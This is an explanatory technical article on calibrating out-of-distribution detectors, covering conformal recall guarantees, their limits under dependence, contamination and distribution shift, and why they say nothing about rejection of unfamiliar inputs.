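# In-distribution recall guarantees and out-of-distribution rejection in learned detectors

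## The detector, its threshold and its two error rates

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether each input to a machine-learning model is similar enough to the model's training data for the model's output to be used. Engineers add these detectors to image classifiers, medical imaging software, language-model services and robots. The detectors are needed because a classifier returns one of its labels for any picture, even if it has no label for what the picture shows.

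A classifier trained on German road signs can be less accurate on Austrian ones, which mean much the same but have slightly different pictograms. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested this on synthetic images of 24 sign types, changing only the pictogram and keeping the background, sign shape and image noise identical. Classifiers trained on the German designs correctly labelled 98.85% of German test images and 82.03% of Austrian ones. A few sign types account for much of the drop. Accuracy on the Austrian truck-trailer sign fell to 1.13%, often because the classifier misclassified it as the plain truck sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained in one region often fail in others. Its worldwide collection has 454 sign types,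 compared with 43 in the standard German benchmark.

The detector is meant to flag such inputs before the car acts on the label. A learned model computes a score s(x) from the input x, and a higher score means a more unusual input. The detector accepts the input if s(x) is at or below a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. The designer decides what happens after a rejection; the car might ignore the label or ask the driver.

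A simple score for a classifier is one minus the probability of its top label. A sign that the classifier labels "no overtaking" with 98% probability scores 0.02, and a sign whose top label gets only 55% scores 0.45. With τ at 0.30, the detector accepts the first sign and rejects the second. But it also accepts an Austrian sign that gets a wrong label with 95% probability, because that sign scores 0.05. Such confident mistakes do occur. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has features that separate the two.

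### Two origins, two decisions

Let P be the distribution that the calibration data represent, for instance German signs as one type of camera records them in ordinary traffic. An input drawn from P is in-distribution (ID), and an input drawn from any other distribution Q is out-of-distribution (OOD). Q could be Austrian signs, German signs under snow, or advertisements that the car's software mistook for signs. The labels ID and OOD describe where an input came from, which may not be clear from its appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, defines OOD more strictly and requires that almost all of Q lie where P has practically no probability. The looser definition suits a detector in use, since a wetter month or a dirtier lens also changes the inputs without making all of them improbable under P.

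Two origins and two decisions make four cases.

| True origin of the input | Accepted: s(x) ≤ τ | Rejected: s(x) > τ |
|---|---|---|
| ID, drawn from P | ID recall, at least 1 − α | False rejection, at most α |
| OOD, drawn from a given Q | Missed OOD input, 1 − β | OOD rejection rate, β |

ID recall is the probability that the detector accepts an ID input. The false-rejection rate α is the maximum probability of rejecting an ID input that the designer will allow, so a detector that meets its target has ID recall of at least 1 − α. The OOD rejection rate β is the probability that the detector rejects an input from a particular Q, so β depends on Q. Each row of the table sums to one. The detector's operating point is its ID recall and β at the threshold in use.

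Moving the threshold trades one kind of error against the other. With a very high τ, the detector accepts everything, so ID recall is perfect and β is zero. Lowering τ never reduces β and never increases ID recall.

A developer can fill in the ID row using only German signs. If the detector accepts 950 of 1,000 German signs that were not used in training, the estimate of ID recall is 95%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. German signs alone are not enough to fill in the OOD row. Suppose all the signs in one neighbouring country score above τ and all the signs in another score below it. Then β is 100% for one country and zero for the other. An estimate computed only from the German data would be the same for both countries, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

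*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) measures both error rates on three artificial data domains. With permitted false-rejection rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the observed rates were close to their settings, at 0.63–1.10%, 4.93–5.23% and 9.85–10.35%. The detector also excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of the points from outside the domain, but measuring this required 5,000 newly generated outside points per repetition. The paper states that its calibration guarantee covers only false rejections.

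### One vocabulary, several meanings

The literature uses conflicting names for the quantities in this table. Most papers treat detection as binary classification, but they disagree on whether ID or OOD inputs are the "positive" class. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers using each convention and some that never state which they use. The *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) counts ID inputs as positive, but its successor by Zhang and colleagues counts OOD inputs as positive.

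| Term in the paper | If ID is positive | If OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | ID recall | OOD rejection rate β |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of OOD inputs accepted, 1 − β | Share of ID inputs rejected |
| FPR at 95% TPR | Share of OOD inputs accepted when ID recall is 95% | Share of ID inputs rejected when β is 95% |

The bottom row causes the most confusion because papers abbreviate both quantities to "FPR95", and their values can differ widely. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of ID inputs and 25% of OOD inputs. Lowering it to −0.29 rejects 95% of OOD inputs but also 61% of ID inputs, so a paper could report either 25% or 61% as this detector's FPR95.

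Recent papers still define FPR95 in both ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), it is the share of OOD inputs accepted. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), it is the share of ID inputs rejected. The declared positive class does not always show which definition a paper uses. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical imaging benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) call OOD inputs positive but measure FPR95 at the point where the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. The safest check is to find out which data were used to set the threshold. For a detector calibrated on ID inputs, the useful reading of "FPR at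 95% TPR" is the share of OOD inputs accepted when ID recall is 95%, or 1 − β at that threshold. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives this definition as a formula and notes the other usage.

"Coverage" is also ambiguous. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), a study of robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, Yu, Li and colleagues use "coverage level" to mean the share of ID inputs that the detector should accept, which is ID recall. The term is also used for classifiers that return a set of labels instead of one, such as "speed limit 30 or speed limit 50". Coverage is then the probability that the set contains the true label, and a coverage of 95% does not measure how many inputs a detector accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) points out that building such sets is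 the traditional use of conformal prediction, the family of statistical methods that also provides the threshold guarantee.

The meaning of α also varies between papers. Yu and colleagues use it for the share accepted, whereas Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use it for the share wrongly rejected. An α of 0.95 in the first paper and 0.05 in the second therefore specify the same recall. Statisticians use the term "power" for β, as does *SCOPE* (2026), which concerns the rejection of unfamiliar requests to language-model services.

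### ROC curves and AUROC

An operating point describes a detector at one threshold, and a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point that a score makes possible. With OOD inputs as the positive class, the curve plots β against the share of ID inputs rejected as τ falls from above every score to below every score. It starts at zero on both axes and ends at 100% on both. A score that carries no information about whether an input is ID or OOD gives a diagonal line.

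The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn ID input, with half credit for ties. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking; some papers print these as 50 and 100. Suppose three ID inputs have scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs have scores 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With τ at 0.4, the detector accepts all three ID inputs and rejects one of the two OOD inputs. With τ at 0.2, it rejects both OOD inputs but also rejects one ID input. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold. Swapping the positive and negative classes also leaves the AUROC unchanged, provided the score's direction is reversed too.

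A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still have a poor operating point. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors with the same AUROC of 84.68%. With thresholds set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, the detectors wrongly rejected 46%, 61% and 63% of ID inputs. Like everything in the lower row of the first table, an AUROC also requires OOD samples, and it holds only for the Q they were drawn from.

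### Kinds of shift

The possible Q fall into broad types, and a detector that handles one may do badly on another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the rule that connects inputs to labels stays the same, so familiar objects appear under new conditions. Semantic shift brings new kinds of object. For the German-trained classifier, the Austrian truck-trailer sign is a covariate shift, because the right label exists and only the drawing differs. Austria's sign against wrong-way driving would be a semantic shift on a real road, because it has no German counterpart and Maletzky and colleagues had to copy it into their German set.

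Real inputs often mix the two. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tests a sign-recognition system on Indian roads, includes a video showing both known signs with unusual shapes, materials or lettering and sign types missing from the 41 training classes.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject covariate-shifted inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) counts them as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that a blurry picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Gutbrod and colleagues object that in medicine, training data are often too scarce for a model to cope with a new scanner or imaging mode, so detecting the change can matter more. Each position is reasonable for its setting. In the table's terms, covariate-shifted inputs come from a Q and have their own β. The designer has to decide beforehand whether a high β on, say, rain-blurred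 signs is desirable.

Benchmarks also sort shifts into near and far. For a classifier of ten kinds of everyday object, Zhang and colleagues class photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near, and digits, surface textures and scenery as far. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) makes a similar distinction for road signs, separating unseen sign types from image patches that show no sign. The boundary is partly conventional. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 diverse classes, Zhang and colleagues abandoned sorting by meaning and grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, with the harder sets classed as near.

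### Why calibration uses ID data only

Calibration sets the threshold from the scores of held-out ID inputs, without changing the score itself. Split conformal calibration does this by ranking those scores, which turns the count of accepted German signs into a guarantee for finite samples. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the test input are equally likely to have come in any order.

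The threshold is tuned without OOD examples for a practical reason, which Seo and Bajcsy give when they observe that OOD states are "by definition, not directly available". In the road sign case, for example, the German manufacturer could photograph Austrian signs and test on those. But Maletzky and colleagues also examined proposed new Austrian pictograms, of which no real-world images existed at the time. Their German-trained classifiers did worse on these (77.35%) than on the current Austrian designs. There would have been no particular reason to expect a threshold tuned to the old signs to work on the new ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues accept either ID data or a separate set of OOD validation data for choosing the threshold, but insist that the OOD data used for the final test play no part in the choice, since nobody can assume to know what unseen inputs will look like.

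Calibrating a detector on ID inputs can guarantee that it accepts a chosen share of future ID inputs, but not that it rejects any share of OOD inputs. The OOD rejection rate depends on the learned score and the distribution shift.

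## Setting the threshold and proving the recall guarantee

The recall guarantee of split conformal calibration comes from counting ranks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the general method for label sets. A detector needs only a simple version because its score depends on the input and not on a label.

1. Fit the score s(x) on the training data.
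2. Freeze the score, including any preprocessing and settings.
3. Score n ID inputs that played no part in the first two steps, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Set τ to the k-th smallest score, or to infinity if k is greater than n.

With 1,000 held-out German road signs and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, which rounds up to k = 951. The detector therefore accepts any sign that scores no higher than the 951st-lowest calibration score. The ordinary 95th percentile would be the 950th score, which gives an average recall of 950/1,001, slightly below the 95% target. The difference matters more in small sets. With 20 calibration inputs, the ordinary percentile gives 19/21, or 90.5%, and the corrected rank gives 20/21, or 95.2%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) identifies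 using n + 1 as the correction that makes the guarantee hold in finite samples.

### The rank argument

We sort the scores of the n calibration inputs and one new ID input from smallest to largest, assuming for now that no two are equal. Under exchangeability, every order of the inputs is equally likely, and the frozen score is computed the same way for every input. The new input is therefore equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.

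The detector accepts the new input exactly when its rank is k or lower. At rank k, only k − 1 calibration scores lie below the new score, so the k-th smallest calibration score, which is τ, lies above it. At rank k + 1, k calibration scores lie below the new score, including τ, and the detector rejects the input. The new input thus has k chances in n + 1 of being accepted:

ID recall = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

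The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the recall, so the detector is only slightly more lenient than the designer specified. Tied scores can only raise recall, because the detector accepts a score equal to τ.

Seo and Bajcsy state this result as a theorem about ID recall. The theorem requires that the developer fix the score before calibration and that the calibration inputs be exchangeable with the new input, given that the new input is ID. Because the theorem conditions on the new input being ID, the guarantee does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs in use. A recall of 95% applies to the ID inputs whether they make up 99% of what the detector receives or half of it.

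The theorem holds even if the score is useless. If a developer replaced the score with a random number generator, the detector would still accept at least 95% of ID inputs. It would accept OOD inputs at the same rate, so β would be at most 5% for every Q. Seo and Bajcsy remark that OOD rejection "is not guaranteed by ID calibration alone". *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) makes the more general point that no theoretical guarantee on β is possible without prior information about the possible OOD distributions.

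### The smallest useful calibration set

With α = 0.05 and n = 19, (n + 1)(1 − α) is exactly 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration score and recall is 19/20, or 95%. With n = 18, the product is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. Yu and colleagues treat the score at rank n + 1 as infinite in this case. The detector then accepts every input, which satisfies the guarantee but makes β zero for every Q.

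The threshold is finite only if the number of calibration inputs, n, is at least 1/α − 1, where α is the permitted false-rejection rate. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 inputs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

Developers can fall below this minimum when checked data are scarce. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) reports experiments on photographs of everyday objects in which one detector had at most 50 hand-checked calibration images. At a permitted false-rejection rate of 1%, that detector had perfect ID recall but rejected no OOD images, so reporting ID recall alone would have hidden the failure.

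### The recall of one calibration set

The rank argument averages over every calibration set the developer might have drawn, but a car manufacturer calibrates once and ships the same threshold in every car. If the 1,000 calibration signs happened to be unusually clean and well lit, their scores would be low, the threshold would be too low, and every car would reject too many German signs.

Seo and Bajcsy derive how much recall varies between calibration sets, using a standard result about ranked random numbers. Let F(t) be the proportion of ID inputs that score at or below t, so the shipped detector's recall is F(τ). If the scores are continuous, applying F to a random ID score gives a number that is uniform between 0 and 1. F(τ) is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the same figure as in the rank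 argument. The derivation needs independent draws from P, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* puts it, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail determines how often a developer draws an unfavourable calibration set. For α = 0.05, the Beta distribution gives these values:

| Calibration inputs n | Rank k | Average recall | Recall that 5% of calibration sets fall below | Share of calibration sets with recall below 95% |
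|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 38% |
| 100 | 96 | 95.0% | 91.1% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.0% | 93.8% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,501 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 49% |

Collecting more calibration data makes a recall shortfall smaller but not less likely. Average recall stays at about 95% for every calibration set size n, so close to half of all large calibration sets give a recall slightly below 95%.

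Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the example of a company that has bought one expensive dataset. The average guarantee holds across many companies with different datasets, which may be little comfort to this company if its own dataset is "unlucky". They also show that stricter targets need more data. Relative to the target α, the spread of the false-rejection rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs. With 1,600 calibration inputs, a true rate above 12% is very unlikely when the target is 10%, but a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible when the target is 1%.

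A developer who wants assurance about the particular calibration set can use the Beta distribution to choose a higher rank. To be 95% confident that the shipped detector has a recall of at least 95%, the developer needs the 99th score out of 100, or the 962nd out of 1,000. This takes at least 59 calibration inputs, because with fewer, even the largest score does not give that confidence.

The higher threshold lets more OOD inputs through. Suppose ID scores follow a standard normal distribution and a shift adds 3 to every score. A threshold at the 95% point, 1.64, rejects 91% of the shifted inputs. Using the 99th of 100 calibration scores raises average recall to 98%, and a threshold at the 98% point rejects only about 83%. Using the 962nd of 1,000 gives an average recall of 96.1%, and a threshold at that percentage point rejects about 89%. A larger calibration set therefore provides the extra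 assurance with a smaller loss in OOD rejection.

Recall measured on a batch of new ID inputs also varies by chance from batch to batch. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the number of accepted inputs in a batch follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which combines this variation with the variation between calibration sets. For 100 calibration inputs and 100 test inputs, the standard deviation of observed recall is about 3 percentage points, so an observed 91% would not be evidence of a fault. With 1,000 of each, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

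### Scores tuned on the calibration data

The rank argument fails if the calibration inputs have influenced the score, because the new input is no longer interchangeable with them. In an extreme case, the score is the distance from an input to its nearest neighbour in a stored set, and the developer adds the calibration inputs to that set. Each calibration input then scores zero because it is its own nearest neighbour. The threshold is therefore zero, and the detector rejects every new German sign that is not an exact copy of a stored one.

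A less obvious mistake is to calibrate several scores on the same inputs and keep the one that looks best. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that the error arises because the calibration inputs affect the choice of score but the test input does not. Suppose a developer has ten scores, each uniform between 0 and 1 on ID inputs and independent of the others. The developer calibrates all ten on the same 19 inputs and keeps the score with the lowest threshold, hoping that it will reject the most OOD inputs. Each detector on its own has an average recall of 95%, but the chosen one averages only about 86%, because the procedure favors scores whose thresholds came out too low by chance.

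The simplest remedy is to divide the held-out data again, using one part to choose the score and another to set the threshold. The same applies to smaller decisions, such as which layer of a network to use, how to rescale its features or when to stop training. If data are too scarce to divide again, other methods can correct for the selection. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* includes the test input in the selection step, which restores the symmetry. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) uses ranks to recalibrate after selection, but it requires the choice to be independent of the calibration data given the test input, a requirement that the developer in the example above would violate.

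### OOD inputs in the calibration set

Large collections of supposedly familiar data often contain some OOD inputs. A set of German signs collected automatically might include a few advertisements or foreign signs. Bashari and colleagues worked out what this does to the false-rejection rate. For n₀ ID inputs and n₁ OOD inputs in the calibration set, they prove that

false-rejection rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F₁),

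where F₁ is the expected share of those OOD inputs that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are blank frames, all of which score very high. The threshold is still the 951st score, but the 49 inputs above it are now the 30 blank frames and only 19 of the 970 ID inputs. The false-rejection rate falls to about 2.1%, and ID recall rises to 97.9%. The recall guarantee still holds, but for the normal scores described earlier, the detector rejects about 83% of shifted inputs instead of 91%. If more than 5% of the set were blank frames, the threshold would be a blank frame's score, and the detector would accept almost every ID input and some blank frames.

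The effect reverses if the score gives low values to the OOD inputs in the calibration set. F₁ is then close to 1, and the bound on false rejections exceeds α. But the increase is small when contamination is light. With 30 such inputs in a calibration set of 1,000, the bound rises from 5% to 5.15%.

Deleting the highest scores to clean the set can do more harm than the contamination, because some of those scores belong to unusual but genuine ID inputs. If a developer deletes the top 30 scores from a clean set of 1,000, the threshold moves down to the 923rd-lowest of the original scores, and average recall drops to 92.2%.

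Bashari and colleagues compared these options on six image test sets with a permitted false-rejection rate of 1%. They contaminated the training data at the same rate as the calibration data. One option was to delete as many top scores as there were OOD inputs. Another was to have a person check the 50 highest-scoring inputs and remove only the OOD ones.

| Calibration set | False rejections at 1% contamination | False rejections at 5% contamination | Relative β at 1% contamination | Relative β at 5% contamination |
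|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top scores deleted | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Top 50 checked by hand | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| All OOD inputs removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

The relative β compares each option with leaving the set unchanged. At 5% contamination, the OOD inputs in the calibration set make the detector lose almost half of the rejections it would have made with a clean set. Deleting the top scores gives the highest β only because it misses the recall target by a factor of more than three. Checking 50 inputs recovers most of the lost rejections. The accompanying theorem applies only when at most α(n + 1) inputs are checked, although in an experiment on a non-image dataset the method also kept false rejections within the target beyond that limit.

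### Uneven groups and changed inputs

An average recall of 95% can hide large differences between groups. If 10% of German signs appear at night, a recall of 97% by day and 77% by night averages to 95%. For a driver who travels mainly at night, the detector would be much less reliable than specified.

We can fix this by calibrating each group separately, which the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues calls Mondrian conformal prediction. The detector must be able to identify each input's group, and each group needs enough calibration data. If 100 of the 1,000 calibration signs are night-time ones, the night threshold is as uncertain as one set from 100 signs in total. Separate calibration also raises the threshold for groups with high scores, such as night-time signs, so the detector may reject fewer OOD inputs at night. We can use smaller groups, but there is no useful guarantee for a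 single image, because a detector with a fixed score and threshold either always accepts a given image or always rejects it.

The guarantee also no longer holds when P itself changes. If ID scores are standard normal and the threshold is 1.64, a dirty lens that adds 0.5 to every ID score reduces recall from 95% to 87%. The calibration data no longer represent these images, though the designer may still consider them ordinary. The same can happen when an online service's legitimate traffic changes.

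In robotics, the robot's own behaviour can cause the change, because a new control policy (the rule by which a robot chooses actions) takes the robot into different situations. Yu and colleagues warn that the recall guarantee "does not automatically extend to policy-shifted rollouts", meaning runs under a policy other than the one that produced the calibration data. The guarantee can fail even if the new policy is safer than the old one. The developer can recalibrate on runs from the new policy, but this also changes what counts as ID. If the new policy takes the robot into states absent from the model's training data, recalibration will raise the threshold until the detector accepts most of them.

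### Dependent time steps

Consecutive video frames resemble each other, as do consecutive robot states, so they are not exchangeable. For example, a viewer would notice if a video's frames were shuffled.

Calibration on such data often works tolerably well anyway, and Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. They first simulated series in which each error was a sum of recent random shocks, with a target of 90%. The method met the target when the errors were independent and fell short when they were not. The shortfall appeared to grow in proportion to the number of steps over which the dependence lasted, and to shrink in proportion to n. They then proved a bound of this form for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. The result covers any score fitted on separate data, including a detector's. For any gap of d steps,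 the loss of recall is at most

d/(n + 1) + 2 × the dependence that remains across the gap.

The second term measures how far two stretches of the series, separated by d steps, are from being independent. If the dependence disappears after 10 steps, the loss is at most 9.9 percentage points for 100 calibration steps and 1 point for 1,000. For a target of 95%, Barber and Pananjady construct series whose actual loss is about a quarter of the best available bound, so no general bound can be much tighter.

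The bound is weaker if the score uses several previous steps. It is also weaker if the calibration frames come directly after the training frames, because the earliest calibration frames may resemble the training frames and their scores may be too low. Leaving a gap between the two sets reduces this problem.

The bound also assumes that the new input continues the same stationary series, but developers often calibrate on a few recordings and then use the detector on a new one. Suppose there are 10,000 calibration frames from ten drives, and the weather gives every frame in a drive the same score. The frames then amount to only ten inputs for calibration. The threshold is the 9,501st score, which belongs to the highest-scoring drive. The detector accepts a new drive unless it scores higher than all ten, so average recall is 10/11, or 91%, instead of 95%.

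Dependence changes the spread of recall as well as its average. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive how observed coverage varies when the calibration and test data are consecutive parts of a dependent series. With very persistent dependence, observed coverage may not approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. The percentages in the Beta table apply only to independent inputs.

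### Calibrating on the maximum of a trajectory

Seo and Bajcsy handle the dependence between steps by treating each trajectory, the sequence of states in one run, as a single calibration input. They take the largest score in each calibration trajectory, rank these maxima in the usual way and use the resulting threshold τ at every step of a new run. The largest score in a run is at or below τ exactly when all its scores are, so the detector accepts every step of a new ID trajectory with probability at least 1 − α.

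The steps within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way, because the rank argument now requires only that whole trajectories be exchangeable. The detector compares each score with the same threshold as the score arrives, so it does not have to wait for the trajectory to end. But n is now the number of trajectories, so a permitted rate of 5% requires at least 19 of them, however many steps each contains.

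A whole-trajectory guarantee is useful when any rejection stops the robot. If recall is 95% per step and a normal run has 100 independent steps, the run has five false rejections on average, and only 0.6% of normal runs have none. For 95% of normal runs to have none, recall per step must be 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%.

This requires a much higher threshold. The following values are for independent steps with standard normal scores, 95% recall for the whole trajectory, and a shift that adds 3 to the score at a single step.

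| Steps in the trajectory | Recall needed per step | Threshold | Rejection of the one shifted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.64 | 91% |
| 10 | 99.49% | 2.57 | 67% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 3.28 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 3.88 | 19% |

In a run of 100 steps, the guarantee reduces the chance of rejecting a brief disturbance from 91% to 39%. A longer disturbance is easier to catch. If it lasts five steps and the scores at those steps are independent, the detector has a 91% chance of rejecting at least one of them. A delay of a few steps may be acceptable, depending on how quickly the robot can do damage.

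Steps in real trajectories usually resemble their neighbours, so the penalty is smaller than in the table. If every step within a normal run had the same score, the trajectory threshold would equal the one-step threshold. The designer can measure the penalty by calibrating both thresholds and comparing them on shifted test runs.

A designer who can tolerate occasional false rejections may prefer to score one randomly chosen step from each calibration trajectory. If all runs have the same length, these scores are exchangeable with the score of a random step from a new run, so the resulting threshold guarantees recall for that step. This threshold is lower than the trajectory threshold, but false rejections accumulate over a run.

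The trajectory guarantee covers only runs no longer than those used for calibration. If the detector is calibrated on runs of 100 independent steps and the robot continues for 200, the probability that the detector accepts every step falls from 95% to about 90%.

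## What the recall guarantee leaves undetermined

A fixed score and threshold divide all possible inputs into an accepted region and a rejected region. The false-rejection rate and the OOD rejection rate are the probabilities of the same rejected region under two different distributions:

α = P(s > τ) and β = Q(s > τ).

Calibration controls α, which from here on means the exact share of ID inputs that the detector rejects, ignoring the small variation between calibration sets. The formula for α does not include Q, so fixing α does not restrict β.

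The manufacturer could show this with German signs alone. It would sort the signs into an accepted pile and a rejected pile, then build Q by drawing from the rejected pile with probability w and from the accepted pile otherwise. The OOD rejection rate β then equals w, so it can be anything from 0%, where the detector accepts every input from Q, to 100%, where it rejects every one. The score, threshold and ID recall are the same throughout. At w = 5%, the draws follow P.

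A detector with the random score described earlier has β = α. Some detectors do worse than this on some shifts.

### A worked example

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which under P are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For road signs, x₁ might measure brightness and x₂ some property of the pictogram. The score is |x₁|, which is how far the brightness is from its average. Under P, |x₁| exceeds 1.96 with probability 5%, so τ = 1.96 gives 95% recall.

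Now suppose the mean of x₁ rises to 3, making the signs much brighter. The threshold of 1.96 is then 1.04 standard deviations below the new mean, so the probability of exceeding it is Φ(1.04) ≈ 85%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The detector also rejects very dark signs, but these add less than one in a million to the rejection probability, so β is about 85%.

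If x₂ moves instead, β stays at 5% no matter how far, because the score does not depend on x₂. Even if the pictogram were 100 standard deviations from anything in the training data, the detector would still reject one sign in twenty, based only on brightness.

Finally, let the standard deviation of x₁ shrink to 0.5, as it might with a new camera that corrects its exposure. The threshold is now 3.92 standard deviations from the mean, and β = 2 × (1 − Φ(3.92)), or about 0.01%. A random score would reject more than 500 times as many of these inputs.

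The score's AUROC is 0.97 for the brighter signs, 0.50 for the changed pictograms and 0.30 for the narrower range of brightness, so no other threshold would make it effective in the last two cases.

The obvious fix is to use both features. The table compares |x₁| with the distance from the average input, √(x₁² + x₂²), which gives 95% recall at a threshold of 2.45.

| Change from P to Q | β with brightness only | β with distance from the average |
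|---|---|---|
| Mean of x₁ moves to 3 | 85% | 77% |
| Mean of x₂ moves to 3 | 5% | 77% |
| Standard deviation of x₁ shrinks to 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Sign of x₂ flips wherever it differs from the sign of x₁ | 5% | 5% |

The new score detects the pictogram shift but does 8 percentage points worse on the brightness shift. The last row comes from *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021). After the flip, bright signs always have a positive x₂ and dark signs a negative one, a pattern absent from P. But each input is as far from the average as before, so neither score changes.

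### Limits that hold for every score

β can take any value when Q can be anything. If Q is close to P, there is an upper limit, and it applies to every score.

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same region. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they can be separated perfectly. The rejected region is one such region, so its two probabilities differ by at most TV:

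β ≤ α + TV.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives the same limit for thresholds estimated from a finite calibration set, averaging over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn.

There is another limit if Q's density is never more than M times P's. Adding up the density over the rejected region gives

β ≤ Mα.

For example, suppose Q is German signs at night, which make up 10% of P. Q's density is then at most ten times P's, so M = 10. This limits β to at most 50% at 95% recall, and to at most 10% at 99% recall. A detector with very high recall must therefore accept most inputs from any sizeable part of P.

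The total variation limit shows when a target is unrealistic. If TV is 10%, a detector with 95% recall can reject at most 15% of inputs from Q. To reject 90% of inputs from Q, it would have to reject at least 80% of ID inputs.

A detector can reject all the inputs that matter even when the limit on β is low. Suppose the traffic in a wet month is 90% ordinary frames and 10% blurred frames that never occur under P. The TV distance between this mixture and P is 10%, so β is at most 15%, but the detector may still reject every blurred frame. If the designer defines Q as the blurred frames alone, TV is 1 and the limit no longer restricts β.

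Distributions that a person would find similar can also be far apart in total variation. If images have 10,000 pixels, each with independent standard normal noise, brightening every pixel by 0.05 shifts each one by a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. But a score that averages all the pixels would reject 99.96% of the brightened images at 95% recall. Shifts that benchmarks call near, such as images of apples and bottles given to a classifier trained on other objects, need not be small in total variation.

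A large distance does not guarantee a large β. Moving the mean of x₂ to 3 gives a total variation (TV) of 87% between the input distributions, but the brightness score still rejects only 5%. Measuring the distance between the distributions of scores instead solves this problem, but *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) points out that TV ignores where two distributions differ. Shrinking the standard deviation of x₁ to 0.5 gives a TV of 32% for the scores and a β of 0.01%, while replacing 32% of ordinary signs with extremely bright ones gives the same TV and a β of 35%.

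Correia and Louizos add that total variation is impractical to estimate without knowing the densities. In practice, the limits are more useful for ruling out a claim or a target than for predicting β.

### The best score for a known shift

If the developer knows both densities, p for P and q for Q, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, among all detectors that reject at most a share α of ID inputs, the one that rejects the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios has the largest β.

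The proof is an exchange argument. Let R* be the region where q/p exceeds a cutoff c chosen so that P(R*) = α. Let R be the rejected region of any other detector that meets the same limit.

1. Remove the overlap between the two regions, which contributes equally to both detectors.
2. What remains of R* has at least as much probability under P as what remains of R, because P(R) is at most α.
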